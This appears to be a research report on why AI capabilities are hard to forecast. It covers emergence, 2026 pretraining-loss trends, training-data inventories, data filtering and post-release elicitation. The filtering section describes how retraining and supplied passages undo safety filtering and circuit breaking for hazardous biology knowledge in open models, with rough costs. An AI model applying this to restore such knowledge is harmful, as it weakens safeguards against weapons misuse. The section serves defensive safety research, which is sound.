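An artificial task helps explain why such learning can be abrupt. Baherwani and colleagues gave models a row of 16 random ones and zeros. Each digit of the output depended on three particular digits of the input, and was 1 if an odd number of them were 1. A model that attends to only two of the right digits does no better than guessing, because the third can always change the answer. The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell sharply each time the model learned the pattern for another output digit. When the researchers built the correct patterns into the attention mechanism, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

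This is stronger evidence of a cause than a curve of test scores, because the researchers changed one part of the model and the ability appeared. It also fits the findings about random seeds, since the necessary pattern forms early in some runs and late or never in others. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the tasks were simple. Nobody has yet shown that a frontier model's ability to find a software vulnerability, for example, depends on a few attention patterns.

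### Evidence from thousands of public models

Most of the famous jumps come from a handful of models. Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, analysed a larger sample from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of mostly open models. One dataset covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, and the other covered 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition as models grew. Scores changed gradually, though not always upwards, and became less predictable above about 7 billion weights on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones.

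These results are good evidence that sudden jumps are not typical of popular benchmarks when researchers pool many models. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when one developer scales up its own model. Suppose ten families of models jump from 0% to 100% on a test, each at a different size. Their average rises in ten steps of ten points, and a smooth curve fits it well. Sun and Wang allowed for differences between architectures, but models with the same architecture can still differ in their training data and methods. Averaging over random seeds would have the same effect, because the average rises smoothly when the share of successful runs rises gradually.

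The sample has other limits. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), an earlier version of the analysis, describes the first dataset in detail. Half the models had fewer than about 6.6 billion weights, and only about 2% had more than 35 billion. About 63% were fine-tuned versions of other models, and 54% used the Llama architecture, so the 1,186 models were far from independent. Even in this dataset, MMLU scores did not start to rise until models had about 1.3 billion weights. Sun and colleagues wrote that their findings do not necessarily refute emergence.

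The second dataset is broader. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts 64 architectures in the same version of the leaderboard, with models ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion weights. But the leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025 and included only open models, so it has none of the closed frontier models whose abilities cause the most concern. It also tests only abilities that already had a benchmark.

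### Why an artefact can still be a surprise

Some people found the work on scoring reassuring. They reasoned that if jumps are artefacts of how researchers score tests, then abilities really grow smoothly and developers can see them coming. Stanford HAI's article, for example, has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

A smooth measure does help a developer that has been tracking it. In the ten-token example, suppose a developer has trained two models with per-token accuracies of 50% and 80%. They give perfect answers 0.1% and 11% of the time, and a straight line through these scores predicts about 21% for the next model. The loss on each token, meanwhile, falls from 0.69 to 0.22, roughly a factor of three. Another fall by the same factor would give a score of 49%. If the next model's per-token accuracy is 95%, its actual score is 60%. The forecast from the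 loss is too low, but a developer using it would still expect a big improvement.

To make this forecast, the developer must think of the task, write questions with known answers and choose a useful measure before the jump. Finding a smooth curve afterwards explains the surprise but does not prevent it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when. Wei and colleagues also could not tell from their own loss curves, which improved early, at what scale the test scores would rise. This difficulty is one reason to watch for precursors of dangerous abilities during training.

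The reassuring conclusion also assumes that partial credit reflects what matters. Stanford HAI's article fairly criticizes all-or-nothing scoring of arithmetic for treating a sum that is wrong by one digit as harshly as one that is wrong by a billion digits. But many attacks on computer systems fail completely if one step fails, and for these a jump in the all-or-nothing score is also a jump in the danger. For example, if a model gets each step of a 20-step attack right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. If its reliability at each step rises to 98%, it succeeds in 67%.

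For other dangerous tasks, such as writing fraudulent emails, the harm may grow gradually with the model's skill. An attacker may also be able to correct mistakes or try again. If a model succeeds on 12% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 72%. Repeated attempts can therefore make a model dangerous before its score on a single attempt looks alarming, but testers can also use them to detect the ability earlier.

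Even a sharp change can be predictable. If an ability always appears at a certain pretraining loss, a developer that knows that threshold can forecast when its next model will reach it, at least while the training data stays similar. But researchers usually find such a threshold by training a model past it, so the first developer to reach it may have no warning.

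## What pretraining loss leaves out, and how its trend changed in 2026

Even a developer that knew all of these thresholds in advance would have to forecast when its models would reach them. That depends on how quickly pretraining loss falls, and in 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall several times faster than before.

### A scaling law describes one recipe

A scaling law holds for one recipe, meaning one combination of training data, model design and training settings. With a good recipe, the regularity can be very strong. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) shows that the training loss curves of models of different sizes lie on top of one another after a simple rescaling, but only if developers adjust the training settings to the model's size in a particular way.

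If a developer keeps its recipe and multiplies its compute by the same factor each year, its models' loss falls by less each year. The model with 1 billion weights in the earlier example had a loss of 2.53, and more compute could remove at most 0.71 of that. By the same formula, the first tenfold increase in compute removes 0.24, the second 0.16 and the third 0.11.

A better recipe changes the formula's constants. If a new recipe makes each arithmetic operation worth ten of the old ones, the developer gains the first 0.24 immediately, without buying any chips. It can predict this gain by fitting a new scaling law to small runs with the new recipe. Outsiders who extend the old curve will be wrong, even if the old law described the old recipe perfectly.

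### OpenAI's thirteen base models

In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, and proposed that developers use such figures to set common limits. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes that quotes that model's developers, explains that this code is not public, so a model cannot score well by having memorised it from the internet. The developers joked that a model is its "monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

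GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 40% to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the earlier rate but takes less than one at the later rate. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan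 Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The earlier line also averages over two quite different periods. It falls by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, or about 0.08 in total, which is roughly the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. OpenAI's curve is therefore closer to a drop, a long plateau and a steeper drop than to a slow decline that suddenly sped up.

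### Why the fall became steeper

The fitted lines do not show what caused the change in trend. OpenAI may have used much more compute, found a better recipe, or done both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish these explanations.

The most detailed explanation so far is in *gw's Shortform* (2026), where the LessWrong commenter gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, OpenAI had a new model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then did several larger training runs with computing power it had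 not yet used. The timing fits, since gw estimates a gap of five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs take three or four months.

gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. The plateau supports it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so if OpenAI had spread the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 evenly over the time until 2026, the rate would have been 0.04 or 0.05 a year. That is about twice METR's earlier rate and a third of its later one. A delay would make the first period look unusually slow and the second unusually fast, without any change in the underlying pace of research.

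If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog, but it could continue if something more lasting has changed, such as AI systems doing much of the research. It is not yet clear from the data which explanation is correct. OpenAI also reported a still lower loss for an unreleased internal model, which METR left out of its fit. One more drop is compatible with either explanation.

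Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape, but he also notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before has a loss per token about 11% higher, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. An uncorrected change of this kind could hide real progress around 2024 and make the plateau look flatter than it was. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

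Ord has also objected that recent models train on more code, so they might improve more on a test made of code than elsewhere. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found some evidence against this. He measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were strongly correlated. Closed models may differ, but testing on code is probably not the main reason for the steep fall.

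### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives the loss of Anthropic's models since Claude 1, released in 2023. The last three data points are for unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model's loss is much lower than that of the earlier models.

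Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so one company's lower loss does not mean its model is better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the curves can be compared. According to Techkoll, METR compared them in an update to its analysis and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggested that this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

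This fits gw's account of a delay specific to OpenAI. A company with no backlog should have a gentler bend in its loss trend, as Anthropic does. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's trend seems to have sped up at all, so a smaller change may also be affecting both companies.

Outsiders could not have relied on compute as a substitute for these curves. 机器之心 also reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said people often overestimate the compute behind its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, many of them far fewer. Inferring Anthropic's progress from the size of its training runs would have missed any gains from better training recipes.

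### What reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan's comparison, summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), includes four OpenAI models. Its scores come from a capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
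|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of this gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the best models gain 16.6 points a year on its index, so the 22-point difference is more than a year of progress at the frontier. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

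Loss still matters. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored ten points higher. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to reach o3's score through pretraining alone. This is a rough calculation from only two models, but it gives an idea of how much ability loss can fail to measure.

The gap exists because a model can work through a problem on most benchmarks but not when researchers measure its loss. To measure loss, they have it predict each token of an existing text immediately. On most benchmarks, it can write out its reasoning, try several approaches and check the results before answering. Suppose reinforcement learning teaches a model to notice and correct half of its mistakes, which raises its accuracy on each step from 95% to 97.5%. Its success rate on a 20-step problem rises from 36% to 60%, even though its first guess at each step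 is no better than before.

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress happens at a fixed loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion weights, and predicted their scores on Epoch AI's index from the base model's loss and the release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) remained when loss did not improve.

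The estimate covers everything except loss that changed over time, including better post-training and more computation when models answer questions. It comes from a small sample, and Ivanov is not sure it applies to closed frontier models. If a company could no longer improve its pretraining, it might also put more effort into reinforcement learning and raise the share.

These gains are uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers started using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning. Because these changes came within the same few months, it is hard to say how much each contributed. But an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark, did not accelerate. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests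 that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. If so, a developer would need to know which tasks its training resembles to guess where gains will appear.

The timing also varies between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attributed the second change to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist asked why it couldn't simply be that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. OpenAI's 2024 speed-up came in the middle of its loss plateau.

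### Why capability indexes did not change course in 2026

The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change. This is puzzling because loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence, so one would expect test scores to rise faster too.

Techkoll describes an explanation that the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed on December 5, 2026. They suggest that models differ both in how well the base model predicts and in how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens, for example to reason before answering. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from better use of tokens at first and more from pretraining later, the total could have grown steadily. In an invented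 example, a company's index gains 1 point from pretraining and 14 from better use of tokens in one year, then 10 and 5 in the next. The index rises by 15 points in both years, although loss falls much faster in the second.

This hypothesis comes from a research note. METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports, and they do not necessarily represent its views. The hypothesis fits the figures for GPT-4o and o3, but the researchers already knew those figures when they proposed it. A better test would be to compare the same models on hard questions that they must answer immediately. If the hypothesis is right, scores under those conditions should have started rising faster in early 2026.

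### What outsiders could have foreseen

Until November 2026, outsiders had to guess at OpenAI's loss. In December 2024, Lee observed in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* that for a year the leading companies had released smaller models with surprisingly strong performance, but no bigger ones that were dramatically better. The published figures now confirm that this was largely right about OpenAI at the time, though as a forecast it would have failed within about fourteen months. Raschka argued in 2025 that pretraining was not reaching a plateau, but he had no loss data from a closed company to support this.

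Even the full series up to the end of 2025 would not have helped much in predicting the acceleration. The fitted line implied a fall of about 0.02 in 2026, and the plateau since GPT-4 implied even less. Forecasters needed to know that OpenAI had accumulated improvements and was about to use them in larger runs. Outsiders who believed the reports of a delay could have expected a catch-up at some point, and Brockman's remark hinted at when, but they had no way to work out how large it would be. OpenAI could test the new recipe on small models first, so the acceleration may have surprised its own researchers much less.

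Predicting which abilities a given loss will bring is harder still. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. That claim is sweeping, but the mathematical results at 0.76 are a good example of a link that became public only afterwards. A developer quoted in *GPT 4.5* said that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

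Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's later rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

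## Why no one can list what a model has learned from its data

Even with a perfect forecast of pretraining loss, a developer would not know which facts and skills a model picks up as its loss falls. Developers cannot find this out by reading the training text either, although they have all of it and a base model learns from nothing else. There is far too much to read, and someone who had read it all still could not list what the model had learned.

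### The size of a training collection

The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A token is about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 24 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 550,000 years to finish, and 10,000 people sharing the work would need about 55 years.

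Other recent collections are similar in size. Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, and Alibaba has not disclosed a figure for Qwen3.8, as *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) notes. The American company Reflection used 23.8 trillion for its first open-weight model, Beam. These totals are what remains after heavy filtering. Epoch AI estimates that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering.

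SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company assembles such a collection. The company gathers web text, code and books, and uses an image-reading model to extract text from PDFs. Fixed rules and other models then discard poor-quality text, and a program removes duplicates. The company chooses how much of each subject to include, repeats some kinds of text, and scores documents by difficulty to help decide their order in training. Because there are 8.2 trillion tokens to process, only software can make the decisions about individual documents.

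Much of the training text is now machine-written. A data company generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the model Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Developers also reuse each other's work. About 70% of the training text described in *Motif 3* (2026) came from Nemotron, a collection published by the chip company Nvidia. A developer that reuses a collection inherits any content its makers didn't notice.

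### What audits have found

In 2023, the makers of public collections of training text usually described how they had built them but not what they contained. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools to count and search the text in such large collections, and applied the tools to ten of them. About half the documents in RedPajama, a collection modelled on the training data of Meta's first Llama models, were duplicates. The largest collection, mC4-en, contained an estimated 200 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. An automatic classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents as toxic, depending on the collection. Some collections contained questions from tests used to evaluate models.

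Nearly 1% of the documents in a collection called the Pile were exactly 8,194 characters long, because they came from a set of mathematics exercises that someone had cut to that length.

People who audit a dataset find only what they search for. One of the ten collections was the English part of LAION-5B, a public set of links to more than five billion captioned images. Elazar and colleagues examined its captions and reported duplicates and email addresses. Two months later, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. Developers had already trained image generators on parts of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites Thiel's report among several that found harmful or abusive material in training collections.

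*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) observes that later auditors keep finding things in training corpora that the builders did not report. The team behind that corpus of old Polish texts therefore audited it before training. For most models, outsiders cannot audit the training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements. Of these releases, 37 met the requirement for size, but only three met the one for the mix of subjects and two the one for the mix of languages. Documentation isn't steadily improving either. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the score fell 11 times and rose six times.

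Developers know more than they publish, and they can search their own text. But they need to know what to search for.

### Knowledge that no single document contains

Even an accurate description of every training document would not give a developer a list of what the model has learned. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on documents that a document-by-document inventory would have listed as English, though a few quoted a phrase or sentence of French. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that researchers found they could get basic French out of the model.

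A model can also learn facts that appear nowhere in its training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance or direction between a known city and a place called only "City 50337". One distance puts the place somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third settles which is correct. Each statement reveals little by itself, but together they identify Paris. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris so that no single distance would reveal the answer.

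They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances or letting it write out its reasoning. Across five hidden cities and ten training runs, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. The models also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, although the training statements never mentioned food.

The study had five tasks in all:

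| Task | What each training document contained | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction from a hidden city to a known one | The hidden city | GPT-3.5 named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of coin flips | How biased the coin was | The probabilities showed whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8 for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
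| Functions | An input and output of a hidden rule, such as 19 and 6 | The rule (here, divide by 3 and round down) | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple rules but struggled with complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed rules | Both rules | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether the sum of several hidden ones and zeros was odd or even | Each hidden digit | GPT-3.5 gave the right digit 80% probability on average |

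The coin task shows that the evidence for something a model learns can be spread across many documents. A model needs at least 122 flips to tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence. A filter that checks one document at a time could not have identified any of these flips as the source of the answer.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the same documents directly into GPT-3.5's prompt, again without letting it write out its reasoning. It essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the parity task, so the trained model had probably combined the evidence during training, where no one could observe it.

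The researchers built these narrow datasets for the purpose, and the results were unreliable on harder problems. The researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to be able to do this with anything dangerous. But they were judging GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Today's models are much stronger and can also write out their reasoning when answering questions.

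What a model learns from one document can also depend on other documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which models learned more from sources that the rest of the training data had shown to be reliable.

### Facts learned in one direction

An inventory of documents would also include facts that the model can't use. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues invented celebrities and trained models on sentences about them, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". When they gave a model the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one, according to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

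*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare. Millions of pages mention Paris as the capital of France, in every possible order, but an obscure film may have only one page that names its director, in one order. Training on reversed copies of the text, with names left intact, helped considerably.

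What a model learns also depends on how it is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Meta's Llama with GLM, a model trained with a different objective. On one test with reversed facts, GLM answered correctly about 80% of the time and Llama never did. Models from two developers could therefore learn different things from the same sentence.

The reversal curse does not apply to every task. In the functions task, models trained only to predict outputs from inputs could also work backwards from an output to the input. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this is because the rules were simple and the models already knew how to invert functions, whereas the link between an invented name and an invented film is arbitrary. So a developer can't tell whether a model will answer a question just by finding the relevant sentence in the training text.

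### Tracing answers back to the text

Researchers have tried to build a partial inventory by working backward from what a model writes. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match a model's answer word for word. This is possible only for models whose training text is public, such as those from the Allen Institute for AI.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the method. The program cuts the answer into tokens and, at the start of each word, looks for the longest stretch starting there that also appears in the training text. It searches a sorted index of every position in that text by repeatedly halving the part that remains, which takes about 42 steps for 4 trillion positions. It then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. For a short biography of Celine Dion, the matches include "Her career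 took off when she won the 1988".

Exact matching misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets but much worse than a competing method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke up the match. Exact matching would also find no source for the statement that City 50337 is Paris, because no training document contains it. Even when there is a match, it shows only that the words were in the training data, not that the model learned the fact from them.

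Data attribution addresses this last problem by estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular output. *TRAK* (2023) tests such a method by training a model further on a set of abstracts and picking out the facts it can output only afterwards. A good method should identify the abstracts that express those facts.

Both approaches start from something the model has already said or done, so they can help explain a surprising ability after someone has found it. To find out what else its model can do, a developer needs to start from the training text and work out which abilities the model learned from it.

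### Removing knowledge before training

Developers can try to keep a model from learning some things even if they can't list everything it learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public attempt, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They had another model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on such topics. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

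The researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology to measure what the models had lost. The longest answer was correct 46% of the time, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder version, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

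O'Brien and colleagues then tried to bring the knowledge back. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid the circuit breaking, which means the knowledge had remained latent in those models. The same training did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, which is good evidence that they had never learned it. Training on the hazardous biology itself, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, restored the knowledge much more slowly in the filtered models than in models with the other safeguards.

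But the filtered models, though they lacked the facts, did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the passage, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

In another experiment, they added documents with deliberately false biology to the training text, hoping to make the knowledge even harder to recover. Instead, training on these documents often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess.

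### Later work on filtering

Filtering whole documents throws away a lot of harmless text and misses stray sentences, such as the bits of French left in GPT-2's training data. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, token filtering hurt performance on medical text as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 7,000. Document filtering was equivalent to a factor of about 30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

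Attribution can help choose which tokens to remove. *Bergson* (2026) trained one of the *Deep Ignorance* models on hazardous biology and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's new knowledge. Removing the tokens selected by this method raised the model's loss on the biology questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts once anyone can download and retrain the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, so getting the text may be a bigger obstacle than computing.

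Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on protein sequences instead of text, after filtering out all viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. However, the filtered models still improved with size, by 36% as much as the unfiltered ones (95% confidence interval: 13% to 60%). This improvement must have come from what they learned about other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 or less.

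Two newer methods act on the model as well as the data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) pushes a model away from unwanted knowledge during pretraining. After this training, a model with 1 billion weights needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to confine such knowledge to a part of the model that developers can delete, but tested this only on very small models.

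### Whether a short list of dangers is enough

A developer could reasonably reply that it only needs to rule out the few abilities that could do serious harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, has sections evaluating the risks of biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

Filtering the training data works well when the danger depends on specialised facts from a small part of the text. *Deep Ignorance* shows that a developer can remove such facts with little extra compute, then check by retraining whether they are gone. Filtering works less well when useful and dangerous abilities draw on the same knowledge. For example, a model finds security flaws using the same understanding of code that makes it helpful to programmers, so removing that understanding would make it less helpful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering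 seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it does little about dispositions, because these don't depend on precise facts.

Search tools weaken the answer further, because a model can look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the information directly, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a procedure that takes expertise to find, understand and adapt.

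Filtering also can't target a danger that nobody has identified. O'Brien and colleagues could build their filter because experts had already identified the hazardous topics, collected documents about them and written test questions.

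## Abilities discovered after release

People discover many of a model's unanticipated abilities only after they start using it. The model may not have changed, but someone finds a better prompt, gives it more time or connects it to a tool, and it succeeds at a task it failed at release.

### How an unchanged model gets better

Prompts matter because a language model continues text, and different openings lead to different continuations. A question that follows three carefully solved examples is more likely to get a careful solution. Extra thinking time helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can do very little if it has to answer immediately. If it writes down intermediate results first, it does more calculation in total and can use those results in its answer.

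Having a model make many attempts helps when someone can pick out the good ones. For example, a programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works. Even without such a check, users can take the most common answer. If a model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are spread over dozens of wrong answers, the most common answer will usually be the right one. Tools can handle parts of a task that a model does badly, such as long multiplication, and a scaffold lets it keep notes over a long task.

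Fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, often changes a model's weights only slightly. It can make the model do by default what it previously did only rarely.

### "Let's think step by step"

In the best-known case, described in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" after each question they gave to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI already offered to customers. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers then sent the question and reasoning back to it with a request for the final answer.

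| Test | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic problems with several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| AddSub (simpler arithmetic problems) | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The prompt "Let's think step by step" helped only on problems that needed several steps, and some of the gains came from the format of the answer. On a test of whether a coin was still heads up after several people might have flipped it, the prompt raised the score from 12.8% to 91.4%. But guessing would earn about 50%, and rewording the request for the final answer raised the score without the prompt to 53.8%. The same rewording made little difference on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, so the improvement there was mostly in the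 arithmetic.

Researchers already knew that models reasoned better after seeing examples of written-out reasoning. Kojima and colleagues note that earlier work had not reported scores without examples, because everyone assumed that such hard problems required them. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised the score of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 12.5% to 43.0%. The score rose to 70.1% when the researchers also took the most common of several answers, still with no change to the model's weights.

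### Measuring an improvement in training compute

It is hard to say whether 30 extra points on a mathematics test are worth more than ten on a test of knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have had to multiply training compute to get the same improvement. There are four steps:

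1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute when it has the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the improvement would also score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to test scores, −log Q = A/C^α, can supply the third step. It gives

C′/C = (log p / log p*)^(1/α).

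In the earlier example, ten times more compute halved −log Q, which makes α about 0.30. A prompt that raises a score from 50% to 60% then has a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.8, and one that raises it to 71% has a gain of 10.

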